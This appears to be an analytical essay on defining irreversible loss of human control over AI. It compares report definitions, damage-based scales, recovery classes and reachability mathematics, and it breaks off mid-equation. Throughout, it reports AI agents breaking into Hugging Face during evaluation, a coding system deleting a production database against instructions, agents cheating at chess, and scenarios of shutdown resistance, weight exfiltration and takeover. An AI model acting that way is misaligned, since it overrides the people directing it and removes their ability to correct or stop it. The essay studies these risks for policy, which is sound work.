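# Can irreversible loss of human control over AI be precisely defined and tested?

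## What the question is, and what a precise and testable answer would need

In writing on artificial intelligence (AI), loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems. Governments, AI companies and many researchers warn that such a loss could be irreversible. They do not agree on what the phrase covers, and few say what observations would show that such a loss had happened.

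Controlling a machine ordinarily means being able to tell what it is doing and to change what it does. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the evidence that governments launched at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, defines control similarly, as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it when it behaves in unwanted ways. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, found no established Chinese definition of loss of control for AI in its *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), and treated the term as the failure to meet whatever control is defined to require. Loss of control in this ordinary sense need not be permanent. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) points out that in aviation the term can mean an aircraft's departure from its intended flight path, from which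 pilots can recover.

The fear of permanently losing control mostly concerns AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Unlike a skidding car, such a system might work out how to defeat people's next attempt to regain control. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of an imaginary machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It has an incentive to make itself hard to switch off, because it cannot fetch coffee once it is off. Most goals are easier to achieve without an overseer who might interfere, so a capable system that learned the wrong goal in training would tend to resist correction, almost whatever the goal was. If it could also copy itself to other computers, people might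 not get a second chance to stop it.

Experts disagree about how strong this reasoning is. Some of the mathematical models behind it falsely assume that every way of generalising from training is equally likely, and many rely on an AI system's "goals", which nobody can yet observe directly. *The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, nevertheless predicts an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade. Other experts think such outcomes are implausible.

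In the summer of 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating them. *AI Is at a Turning Point* (Bengio, 2026) called recent cybersecurity incidents a "real-world preview" of losing control of AI. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards (Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*). *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) then defined control as lost when people cannot "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts on its own. Neither this definition nor the one in the European Union's code of practice for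 AI developers addresses whether people could regain control. "Loss of control" is therefore now used both for the Hugging Face attack, which people halted within the summer, and for the end of human influence over the future.

### Wiener's warning

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who wrote *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in organisms and machines, described the problem more than sixty years earlier. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he disputed the common belief that people can interfere at any time with a machine they have made. He allowed that people may eventually understand any machine they build, but that understanding may come long after the machine has finished its task, when it is too late for criticism to change anything.

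Wiener's central argument is that human action works by feedback. A person watches what is happening, compares it with what ought to happen, and corrects. To stop a machine, a person therefore needs an action that would stop it and has to learn in time that the action is needed. Wiener's driver has working brakes but still hits the wall. His sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to carrying water, might have drowned if he had needed to search his master's library for the spell that stops it. In a slower case, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener's practical rule is that where a machine's action is "so fast and irrevocable" that we lack the data to intervene before it is complete, we had better be quite sure that the purpose we gave it is the one we really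 want.

For Wiener, irrevocability depends on how fast the machine acts compared with how fast its overseer can intervene. A machine that one overseer cannot stop in time might be safe with a quicker or better-informed one. The last chance to intervene can also pass before any damage is visible, which makes it hard to date when control was lost.

However, Wiener used the word "control" inconsistently within one short article. He wrote that draughts-playing programs, which could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, had escaped the "completely effective control" of their maker, although anyone could have unplugged them. He was referring there to moves that the programmer did not foresee, but he also applied the word to disasters that nobody can reverse.

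### What the International AI Safety Report changed

The closest thing to an agreed modern definition comes from the international report series. Its first version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), used the phrase "irreversible loss of control" and added that this would not necessarily be catastrophic. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* defined a loss of control scenario as one in which general-purpose AI systems (those able to do many kinds of task) come to operate outside anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control". It repeated the caution about harm, with the example of computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. Permanence and severity therefore need separate definitions.

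In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) kept most of the sentence but changed its ending to describe regaining control as "either extremely costly or impossible".

The word "costly" in the new wording allows for cases in which people could regain control, but with terrible consequences. The old phrase could be taken to mean that they had no way to do so. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, bases a scheme on this distinction. People need a response plan for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly, but can plan only for prevention where it would be impossible. The response might go as far as shutting down power grids or communications networks. Gruetzemacher also argues that preparation can move a case from one class to the other, for instance if people install physical switches for rapidly shutting down energy infrastructure.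 If that is right, irreversibility depends partly on human readiness, and nobody could determine it by examining the AI system alone.

Less obviously, the two definitions also differ in whether they depend on what people know. Whether a path is "clear" depends on what people know at the time, but whether regaining control is very costly or impossible does not. The definitions can therefore give opposite results. Suppose everyone knows that cutting off a continent's electricity would end an incident. The path is clear, so the 2025 definition does not apply, but taking it would be very costly, so the 2026 definition does. Now suppose a low-cost remedy exists but no one has thought of it. There is no clear path, so the 2025 definition applies, but regaining control would be neither impossible nor very costly, so the 2026 definition does not. The 2026 edition contains both wordings, because its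 glossary still uses the old one.

The new phrase doesn't include a figure either. It leaves open how much is "extremely" costly, who bears the cost, and whether regaining control after eighty years counts as a recovery. There is a separate dispute over whether "irreversible" should mean impossible, too costly or too slow to undo.

### Passive and active loss

The report series also distinguishes two ways humans could lose control. In passive loss, people hand over important decisions to AI systems and stop meaningfully supervising them. The decisions may be too fast, complex or opaque to check, or people may trust the systems so much that they no longer try. Competition encourages this, because a company or government that keeps humans in charge of every decision may fall behind one that does not. In active loss, AI systems undermine control, for example by hiding what they are doing or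 making themselves difficult to shut down. Someone may have built or instructed a system to do this, or the behaviour may be an unintended result of training.

Most research concerns active, unintended loss, and Bengio and colleagues confine their chapter on loss of control to the active kind. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) gives one reason for this focus, arguing that a system that resists correction is harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable. This is plausible, since a resisting system can adapt to each countermeasure. But passive loss may also be hard to reverse if hospitals, banks and ministries can no longer run without an AI system, even when its off switch works.

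Human skill may fade too. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours unaided was about 6% lower after several months of working with AI support. This is a small, measured example of the mechanism in one specialty, far short of a civilisation that cannot manage without its machines. A definition based only on whether a system obeys a stop command would miss passive loss.

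### Four requirements

According to Stix and colleagues, a vague definition of loss of control may lead officials to raise the alarm over events that fall well short of it, or to miss early warnings of a real one. To help prevent both errors, a definition has to meet four requirements.

1. It names what is measured. This might be the cost of recovery, the number of people harmed, or the chance that a shutdown order succeeds. "Outside of anyone's control" names nothing of the kind until someone says which abilities make up control.
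2. It states a threshold, the value at which control counts as lost. "Extremely costly" names a quantity and stops there.
3. Two observers with the same evidence would reach the same verdict. The word "reliably" in the UN panel's definition is a likely source of trouble. If operators stop a system at the third attempt, one observer may call that control and another may call it luck.
4. It can be applied before the event, while people are still able to act on the answer.

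The fourth requirement, that the definition also support a forecast, is the most demanding. It is needed because people may be unable to act on a finding that comes only after an irreversible loss of control. A critic could say that the requirement is too strict, since seismologists can define an earthquake without being able to predict one. That is a fair objection for events that people survive and learn from. An estimate of how likely recovery would be from the present state, with a stated margin of error, would meet the requirement.

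A term is precise if it names a measure and fixes a threshold, and testable if observers can apply it before the event and agree on the result. "The top of the market" is precise but not testable if it means the day on which a share's price is higher than on any other day, earlier or later. Anyone with the complete record of past and future prices could identify that day. But an investor cannot tell on the day itself whether it is the top, and even years of lower prices do not rule out a later rise. "Irreversible" has the same structure, because it is also a claim about everything that could still happen.

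Bengio and colleagues report that it is still difficult to say when an AI model would be likely enough to undermine human control that safeguards should be compulsory. Even with an agreed threshold, they add, capabilities may combine in ways that make it hard to tell when a model has crossed it. In July 2026, the Singapore Consensus, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, still listed "defining clear, operationalizable red lines" for loss of control among its priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026).

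### Five views

There are five views on whether and how irreversible loss of control can be made precise and testable. Stix and colleagues grade loss of control by how much harm an event does and how hard it is to interrupt. A mathematical approach models people and machines as one system, and defines irreversible loss as reaching a state from which no action available to people can restore control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control as people's ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. Others place the loss at a point of no return, after which nobody can keep or restore control, and which may come well before any visible takeover. Sceptics hold that no observation could test the concept.

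## The view that loss of control is a matter of degree, measured by harm and difficulty of recovery

A graded definition treats loss of control as a matter of degree. Officials who use one need only estimate how much harm an event is doing and how hard it would be to end, without determining when control is finally lost. Emergency planners already make such estimates for floods, blackouts and epidemics.

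Officials lack an agreed trigger for an emergency response to AI loss of control. RAND, a US policy research institute, found in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that AI companies' safety frameworks had no clear threshold for when an incident should set off such a response. It urged governments and developers to agree on a shared definition and on criteria for detection. A written question in the UK Parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), was about how the science department defines AI loss of control and whether other departments share the definition. The minister's reply, in March 2026, began with experts' concerns rather than a definition.

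An all-or-nothing definition of loss of control can be too broad or too narrow for officials to use. Stix and colleagues describe two small incidents from 2025. A coding system wiped a production database although its user had told it to change nothing, and OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase when a user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Both incidents count as loss of control if the term means that people cannot reliably direct a system, but neither does if it means that people have no clear path back to control. Under the second definition, officials may have nothing to act on until very late. A graded definition would let them place a deleted database and a machine takeover on the same scale and reserve emergency powers for the upper part of it.

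### Apollo Research's scale

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, drew up the most developed scheme of this kind so that governments could start preparing now. They derived it from other people's descriptions of what might go wrong, starting with 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies and passing them through three filters.

1. The work had to contain a scenario, meaning either a detailed story of the events leading to an outcome or a detailed argument for how an AI system could bring it about.
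2. The scenario had to count as loss of control. Most of the works never used the phrase, so the reviewers checked each scenario against four definitions: those in the EU code of practice, a US Senate bill, the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* and the Singapore Consensus. A scenario that reasonably fitted any one of them passed, and 40 did.
3. The outcome had to be concrete enough to price. Only 12 scenarios were.

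For six of the 12 scenarios, Stix and colleagues found a published estimate of what the same or a very similar event would cost. For the other six they made rough calculations, assuming the event took place in the United States if the scenario didn't specify a location. Four of the scenarios end in human extinction, two involve engineered pandemics, and two involve the disruption of critical infrastructure. There is one scenario each about war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people.

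Stix and colleagues then plotted the 12 by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects, and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun, which includes both preventing the AI system from doing further damage and halting the process it has already started. They measured severity and persistence in money. Studies of blackouts, heatwaves, recessions and banking crises have found that disasters tend to cost more when they hurt more people more badly or take longer to stop.

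The formula that turns dollars into a score is

score = 100 × log10(dollars) / log10(5.5 × 10^14)

so that a loss of $1 scores 0 and a loss of $550 trillion scores 100. The logarithm is there because the 12 scenarios range from $30 billion to $550 trillion, and on an ordinary scale all but the largest would sit in a heap near zero. Each extra point multiplies the loss by about 1.4, and ten extra points multiply it by about 30.

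The lower boundary comes from the US government's 2011 Strategic National Risk Assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused at least $1 billion in losses. Adjusted for inflation, that is about $1.4 billion. The logarithm of 1.4 billion is 9.146 and the logarithm of 5.5 × 10^14 is 14.740, so the threshold's score is 100 × 9.146 / 14.740, or about 62.

Deviations fall below 62. They cause some harm or inconvenience and are easy to contain. Bounded loss of control covers events that do great damage and are hard to contain, though people can still contain them, perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is the top corner of the graph, where events are as severe as possible and nobody could ever reverse them. Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded and four are strict. In one bounded scenario, by Kalra and Boudreaux, an AI system locks administrators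 out of critical infrastructure, severely slowing hospitals and ports. People take the systems offline and slowly recover, although the AI resists removal.

A logarithmic scale suits rough information. Overestimating the damage twofold changes the score by only two points, and a tenfold error changes it by about seven. Two teams with quite different estimates would therefore give most large disasters the same grade. They might disagree when the score is near 62. A team that estimates the damage at $1 billion would grade the event as a deviation, while a team that estimates it at $2 billion would grade it as a bounded loss of control.

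### One price for two axes

The graph has axes for severity and persistence, but Stix and colleagues estimated only severity. They used the same estimate for persistence because the scenarios seldom discuss persistence in detail. Every scenario therefore lies on the diagonal, and its persistence score adds no information.

Total damage is a poor measure of persistence, the scale's second axis, even though damage grows with duration. Total damage is roughly the damage per day multiplied by the number of days, so the same total can result from very different durations. A loss of $30 billion could come from one day at $30 billion or from more than eight years at $10 million a day. The scale can therefore rank incidents in the wrong order. An AI trading system that destroys $300 billion of value in an hour and stops when an operator flips a switch scores 78 for persistence. A self-copying program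 that nobody can eradicate, and that costs its victims $20 million over a decade, scores 50.

Stix and colleagues acknowledge that monetary cost does not always match severity and persistence, but believe that it nearly does for the scenarios on the graph. This is easy to accept for the four extinction scenarios, but the other eight have no separate estimate of persistence to compare with the cost.

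Even a separate measure of persistence would not measure irreversibility. Stix and colleagues compare interrupting the harm to stopping a row of falling dominoes partway, without standing the fallen ones back up. If an AI system erased the only copy of a country's land records in a minute and then obeyed an order to stop, its persistence would be very low. The damage would be permanent, but people would have lost control of the system for only a minute. An official worried about irreversible loss of control needs to distinguish how long the damage lasts from how long people lose control.

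### Where the lower boundary falls

The 12 scenarios provide little reason to place the line at $1.4 billion in particular. The least costly has a cost of $30 billion, a score of 71, so any threshold between the two figures would leave the same 12 scenarios above it. The number depends on the choice of precedent. Stix and colleagues took the highest of several thresholds in the 2011 assessment, which set the threshold for earthquakes, floods, wildfires and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure at $100 million. If an AI system carried out a cyberattack that blacked out a region at a cost of $500 million, the attack would therefore be a national-level event by the US government's standard but a deviation on Apollo's scale.

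Because no concrete scenario fell below the threshold, Stix and colleagues inferred that "loss of control" does not refer to events that small, or to anything AI systems had done by 2025. The absence of such scenarios is weak evidence, since people who write scenarios about future AI mostly write about disasters. Minor mishaps appear in news reports, which the review did not cover.

The use of the term "loss of control" has since changed. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) applies it to that year's events at OpenAI and Anthropic. These include the attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents tried to find out how they were being graded in an evaluation, and an attempt by agents to upload malicious software to a public repository. Apollo's scheme classes these events as deviations, the same grade as the unwanted purchase, if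 the damage came to less than $1.4 billion.

Stix and colleagues acknowledge that some deviations may be early warnings of something much worse. But a scale of damage cannot identify those deviations, because a near miss does little harm. Hundreds of agents acting together against their instructions would get the same score as a billing error that did equal damage.

### Extinction and disempowerment

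All four scenarios in the strict grade end with everyone dead. Extinction rules out recovery, but people might also survive, even in good health, under machines they could never again direct. Gruetzemacher's cases where regaining control is impossible include some in which humanity is marginalized indefinitely.

At this end of the scale, monetary cost is a poor guide to whether a disaster is permanent. A disaster half as costly as the top mark scores 98, whether its survivors rebuild everything within two centuries or never do. Stix and colleagues found no numerical definition of existential catastrophe (the destruction of humanity's long-term potential) in the literature, and they present their upper boundary as an illustration. They add that extinction may be over-represented among the concrete scenarios because it is so easy to price, and that future work might do better to record the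 event just before it.

A larger gap is disempowerment without deaths, which Stix and colleagues leave out as too uncertain for their method. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen without any AI system seizing power. They say economies and states have served human interests largely because they needed human workers, taxpayers and voters. As AI replaces people in those roles, institutions have less reason to look after them. A state funded by taxes on AI profits depends less on its citizens, and companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to shape policy and public opinion in favour of replacing more. The paper concludes that the resulting loss of influence could be "effectively irreversible".

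Economic output might grow throughout this process. The formula takes the logarithm of the economic loss, which would then be zero or negative, so the result would be undefined. The scheme therefore omits one of the main routes to permanent loss of control, and its unit of measurement would not suit that route even if the uncertainty were resolved.

Stix and colleagues intend their boundaries to help people discuss the subject, and do not claim that any of them is exact. They accept that economic impact may be an imperfect proxy, and suggest that others might score each affected person's health between 0 and 1, or measure wellbeing. This is a reasonable defence of a first classification, but it is less useful to an official who has to justify emergency measures by citing a number. A health score would also improve only the severity axis, and persistence needs its own measure. One candidate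 is the time between the first serious attempt to stop a system and the attempt that succeeds, which investigators could often establish from an incident's records.

### Gruetzemacher's classes

Gruetzemacher's taxonomy grades loss of control by how difficult control is to regain, regardless of the damage. It sets aside cases where recovery is impossible and divides those where recovery is extremely difficult by cause. Adversarial cases resemble active loss, since an AI system intentionally undermines human control. Accidental cases include passive loss through dependence on AI and failures in how AI systems interact. For example, systems might compete for electricity or money so quickly that they exhaust the supply before anyone can intervene.

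Recovery depends partly on the cause. An accidental failure should end once people break the links between the systems involved, but that may not stop a system that resists. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends different responses to the two.

Adversarial cases vary by how capable the system is and how deeply it has embedded itself in infrastructure. A highly capable system that has only just escaped still depends on computers that can be found, so people have a short time to act. Once embedded, the same system may have prepared for every attempt to contain it. A swarm of crude, self-copying agents can be hard to eradicate because it is so widespread. Accidental cases vary by speed and by how embedded the systems are, from a sudden chain of failures resembling a stock-market flash crash to a "slow capture" of institutions over years.

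This arrangement avoids two faults of the dollar scale. It separates difficulty of recovery from harm, so the swarm can be hard to remove without being especially destructive. It also includes gradual disempowerment, as an accidental case. But it classes recovery from gradual disempowerment as "extremely costly", whereas Kulveit and colleagues think that gradual disempowerment could be effectively irreversible. Choosing between "extremely costly" and "impossible" would require estimating a society's chance of recovery after decades of dependence, and the arrangement gives no method for doing that.

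Gruetzemacher separately sorts incidents into three severity classes. Class 0 incidents do not merit significant restrictions on critical infrastructure, Class 1 incidents do, and Class 2 incidents merit a widespread emergency shutdown. This is circular for an official deciding whether to shut down the power grid, because the class depends on whether a shutdown would be justified. Class 0 also fits awkwardly with Gruetzemacher's claim that regaining control can be extremely costly in every class, because it includes incidents that developers can trivially halt by themselves.

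Gruetzemacher concedes that the boundaries between classes are unclear, and does not cover how to detect or verify an incident. This omission matters most for telling accidental cases from adversarial ones. A system deliberately undermining its overseers would have good reason to make its actions look like a malfunction, so officials might have to choose a response before they knew which kind of case it was.

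### Whittlestone and Hobbs's three conditions

Whittlestone and Hobbs, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, define loss of control by its causes. According to Gruetzemacher's summary, their *Misalignment, Incorrigibility, and Empowerment* (2026) lists misalignment, corrigibility and empowerment as the conditions for losing control. As the terms are usually used, a misaligned system pursues something other than what people intend. Corrigibility is a system's disposition to accept correction, modification and shutdown, and the danger is its absence. An empowered system can affect the world on a large scale.

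Combining the three is appealing because any one of them is tolerable alone. People can retrain a misaligned system that accepts correction. They can ignore or delete a system that refuses correction but has no access to anything important. *SysAdmin* (2026), which measures power-seeking in leading AI models, makes a similar distinction. It describes an experiment in which AI agents told to beat a chess program cheated by manipulating the game when they were losing. The agents misbehaved, but nobody lost control of anything that mattered. *SysAdmin* reserves the term "loss of control" for cases where a system has both the capability to take control and the propensity to use it.

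In November, *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) proposed another set of three conditions, under which control is lost only when a misaligned motive, a capability that enables harm and the evasion of monitoring occur together. The first two closely resemble misalignment and empowerment. The third differs from incorrigibility, since a system might openly refuse to shut down, or might hide its mistakes and still switch off when told. The study applied its framework to current systems and found that the risk depends on all three factors jointly, rather than simply rising with capability. It also used the results to design changes that reduced failures in deployment without weakening the models' general abilities.

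If all three of Whittlestone and Hobbs's conditions are necessary, a powerful system that nobody can switch off but that does exactly what people want would not count as a loss of control, because it is not misaligned. Yet people could no longer direct, correct or stop it, even if they changed their minds about what they wanted. Gradual disempowerment raises the opposite difficulty, because people could lose their influence even if every AI system in a government accepted correction. The three conditions could still apply if one assessed the institutions as well as the machines, but it is much harder to say what would count as correcting an economy.

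### How the proposals meet the four requirements

| Proposal | What it measures | Threshold | Agreement between observers | Use before the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stix and colleagues | Damage in dollars, used for both severity and persistence | $1.4 billion at the bottom; an illustrative line at the top | Likely for large disasters, doubtful near the lower boundary | Can grade a scenario, but cannot tell whether it has begun |
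| Gruetzemacher | Difficulty of regaining control, with no unit | None; the boundaries are grey | Doubtful, especially on whether a case is adversarial | Useful for planning; leaves out detection |
| Whittlestone and Hobbs | Misalignment, corrigibility and empowerment | Each condition would need its own | Depends on tests for goals that nobody can observe directly | Possible in principle, because all three can be present before any harm |

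Only Apollo's scale has a figure that an official could write into a regulation today, and that figure is least useful during an incident. Damage accumulates, so the running total is lower than the final one until the damage stops. Suppose an outage has cost $200 million by its third day. It scores 56, which makes it a deviation. If the cost reaches $40 billion, the score will rise to 72, which makes it a bounded loss of control, but officials will have treated it as a deviation in the early days, when intervention was easiest. They could use forecasts of the final cost instead, but then two observers would have to agree on the forecast.

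Stix and colleagues recognise a version of this problem. They call loss of control a creeping problem, in which a society may be on course for disaster before any damage appears. Their separate "state of vulnerability" concerns what AI systems could do if something set them off, and does not depend on damage having occurred.

Whittlestone and Hobbs's conditions are better suited to early use, because testers can check whether a model refuses shutdown even if it has never harmed anyone. But it is hard to reach a verdict from such tests. A model may behave well because it recognises a test, and a refusal in a laboratory is little evidence of whether people could stop the same model once thousands of businesses relied on it.

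The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes grading warning signs on five levels, starting from Level 0, at which nobody has observed any indicator of loss of control in research, testing or live use. The behaviours it lists include copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) to outside servers and getting round shutdown mechanisms. Two observers could check most of these against computer logs before serious harm occurred, without putting a price on harm or guessing at a motive. They would learn how much evidence of danger had built up, but would still need a separate estimate of whether people could regain control if the danger materialised.

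## The view that irreversible loss is a mathematical property of a system of people and machines

Engineers already have exact ways to ask whether anyone could rescue an aircraft or a robot from its present condition. We can ask the same question about people, AI systems and the institutions around them, treated as a single system. On this view, loss of control is irreversible if nobody could rescue that system, even if the AI has done little damage and nobody has noticed the loss.

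### States that no available action can rescue

Wiener's driver, who hits the wall with working brakes, is a simple case. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 metres per second and its brakes can slow it by 6 metres per second every second. It needs 30² / (2 × 6) = 75 metres to stop. At 60 metres from the wall, the car is undamaged and the driver has full use of the brakes, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. With brakes two-thirds stronger, the car would stop in 45 metres, so the driver could still avoid the crash from the same position and speed.

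Reachability analysis extends this calculation to more complicated systems. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes how the analyst starts with the unsafe states and works backwards to every state that could lead to them. For two aircraft, the unsafe states include any in which they are within five miles of each other horizontally, the minimum separation that US regulators require. The backward reachable set contains the earlier states from which one pilot cannot be sure of avoiding such an approach, however well that pilot flies. The method treats the problem as a game between a controller and a "disturbance", which stands for everything the controller does not choose. It assumes the worst possible disturbance, which can respond instantly to each of the controller's moves.

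*Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) gives the current form of the test. Each state x has a value V(x, t), the safety margin that remains if the controller and the disturbance both play as well as possible. If V is positive, the controller can keep the system out of the unsafe set until the end of the period considered; otherwise, the disturbance can force the system into that set.

For loss of control, people would be the controller, and the disturbance would be the AI system and bad luck. This suits active loss, in which the AI system really is an opponent. But the test is pessimistic because it assumes a perfect opponent. Many states would count as lost only because a flawless adversary could exploit them, even if no existing AI system could.

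### Staying within limits, and getting back to them

The mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin studied how to keep a system within acceptable limits indefinitely. *The Cost of Restoration as a Way of Defining Resilience* (Martin, 2004) explains his central idea, the viability kernel. This is the set of all acceptable states from which at least one course of action keeps the system acceptable for the whole period of interest, which may be infinite. If the system is outside the kernel, it will break the limits at some point, whatever its managers do.

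The kernel can be much smaller than the set of states that look acceptable today, because from some states a system can avoid failing at the next step but must fail later. *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) describes such states and finds the kernel by elimination. A computer starts with every state that has at least one action that avoids immediate failure, then removes any state where all such actions lead outside the set. Each removal can leave other states with no action that stays in the set, so the computer repeats the process until there are no more states to remove.

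A system outside the kernel might break the limits and later return, so its loss of control may not be permanent. The states from which it can return to the kernel form the kernel's capture basin. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) uses capture basins to classify states by whether managers can reach a desirable region and whether they can stay there. If people are about to lose control but could regain it, the system is outside the kernel but inside its capture basin. The loss is irreversible only if the system is outside both.

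Martin's example is a lake that fertiliser from nearby farms can turn from clear to turbid. Phosphorus flows in from the farms, and a fixed proportion b of what is in the water disappears at each step. Once the water contains a lot of phosphorus, the sediment on the lake bed releases more. With b at 0.8, a turbid lake becomes clear again only if the farms cut their inflow far below the level at which the lake became turbid. This is hysteresis, the property of a system that does not return to its old state when the cause of a change is removed. With b at 0.4, the sediment alone keeps the lake turbid even if the inflow stops completely. In this model, whether people can restore the lake therefore depends on b, which can be measured.

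Whether a loss is irreversible also depends on which actions count as available. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) models a lake and a neighbouring farm, and finds states in which even the most severe permitted control fails. Its three remedies are to accept looser limits, permit stronger controls, or change how the system behaves. Dredging the sediment from Martin's lake would change how the system behaves, while Gruetzemacher's physical switches for cutting power would be a stronger control.

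### Whether anyone knows the way back

The simplest reachability analysis assumes that people know how the system works. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, dropped this assumption. They studied reinforcement learning, in which an AI agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Most learning methods at the time assumed that an agent could get from any state to any other, and so could eventually undo every mistake, but a robot helicopter cannot undo a crash.

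Their alternative is to allow only exploration policies under which the agent could return home with at least a chosen probability, whenever somebody called it back. Deciding whether such a policy exists is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore used a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly, but it also rules out some safe exploration.

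One of Moldovan and Abbeel's examples bears on the 2025 definition of loss of control, under which there is no clear path to regaining it. An agent can move to a place from which either the upper or the lower route certainly leads home, but the two are equally likely and the agent cannot tell which is right. They count the move as unsafe because they require a single return plan that works across the possibilities the agent considers likely, and having a different plan for each possibility is not enough. Applied to AI, this would mean that a remedy nobody can identify adds little to the chance of recovery.

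Another example shows why a list of safe states is not enough. Two policies pass through the same state, but one returns home with a probability of at least 80% and the other is certain to end in a trap. Similarly, people may be in a position they could recover from but follow a policy that loses the chance to recover. A forecast of loss of control therefore has to account for both what people could do and what they are likely to do.

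### Counting what is out of reach

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted to discourage AI agents from doing needless permanent damage. They measured how reachable a state y is from a state x by

R(x; y) = the maximum, over all policies, of the expected value of g^N

where N is the number of steps the policy takes to get from x to y, and g is a discount factor of at most 1. If g is 1, R is simply the best available chance of ever getting to y. If g is 0.99, a certain return that takes 100 steps scores only 0.37, so the measure also penalises slowness.

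A penalty of 1 − R for irreversible damage, with R calculated for a return to the starting state, doesn't discourage further damage after the first irreversible loss. An agent that has broken one of 100 vases can never return to the starting state, so it has already incurred the maximum penalty and has no reason to spare the other 99. A yes-or-no definition of irreversible loss of control has the same flaw, because it wouldn't distinguish between people permanently losing control of one power station and of every power station.

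Krakovna and colleagues' solution is relative reachability, the average reduction in R across all possible states compared with a baseline. In a world of 100 vases that the agent can break but not mend, breaking one makes half of all combinations of whole and broken vases unreachable, for a score of 0.5. Breaking ten scores 0.999, and breaking all 100 scores barely higher. The measure also counts every state equally, so a version for loss of control would need weights for how much each lost option matters.

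The choice of baseline affects behaviour too. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' small simulated worlds, a conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi towards a hungry customer. An agent that must preserve the starting state takes the sushi off the belt, because eating it is irreversible. Krakovna and colleagues instead compared each outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at its last step. A measure of lost human control also needs a baseline. If the baseline is human control in some past year, every task that people have gladly handed over since then counts as a loss. If the baseline is a world without AI, somebody has to estimate what that world would have been like.

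### A definition by recovery probability

These ideas are enough to build an example of a precise definition. Let the recovery probability of a state x be

P(x; T, B) = the maximum, over the policies available to people, of the probability that they regain lasting control within time T at a cost of at most B

Then x is irreversible for time T, cost B and cut-off ε if P(x; T, B) is less than ε.

Ecologists have used a closely related definition. *Extending the viability theory framework of resilience to uncertain dynamics* defines a "probability of resilience" as the highest achievable probability of reaching a robust state within a given period. A robust state is one where the system will probably remain acceptable for a long time, so a momentary return doesn't count. De Lara (2018), in *A Mathematical Framework for Resilience*, similarly requires everything that happens afterward to be acceptable,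 including the actions people take to keep it so. A probability also suits a system under constant random shocks better than a fixed boundary does. Mathias, Deffuant and Brias (2024) point out in *From tipping point to tipping set* that such a system can move back and forth between the regions that attract it.

Suppose the best available policy has a constant 0.1% chance of restoring control each month. The probability that it succeeds within ten years is 1 − 0.999^120, or 11%. Within a century it is 1 − 0.999^1200, or 70%. With ε at 0.2, the same state is irreversible over ten years and reversible over a hundred. The classification changes when the period reaches about 18 years and 8 months. Over unlimited time recovery is certain, so a state with any constant, nonzero chance of recovery would count as reversible.

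The result is different if the chance of regaining control shrinks as the AI system becomes more entrenched. If the monthly chance starts at 0.1% and halves every year, the probability that people ever regain control is only about 2.4%, so the state is irreversible at ε = 0.2 for every T. How quickly the chance shrinks may therefore matter more than how large it is at the start.

The example also shows how much evidence is needed to apply the definition. If the true chance of recovery is 0.2% a month, the probability of recovery within ten years rises to 21%, and the state counts as reversible. To rule out a monthly chance of 0.2% with 95% confidence, observers would need about 1,500 months (125 years) of failed attempts. Pooling similar cases would shorten the wait, but there are none, so the monthly chance has to be estimated from a model of how people and AI systems interact.

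### Park, Kim and Han's model

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, offer such a model for passive loss through dependence on AI. It describes a society with two quantities between 0 and 1. H is human skill, and D is delegation, the share of tasks that people hand to AI. A third number, K, is the AI's capability compared with human experts. The equations are

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

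dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

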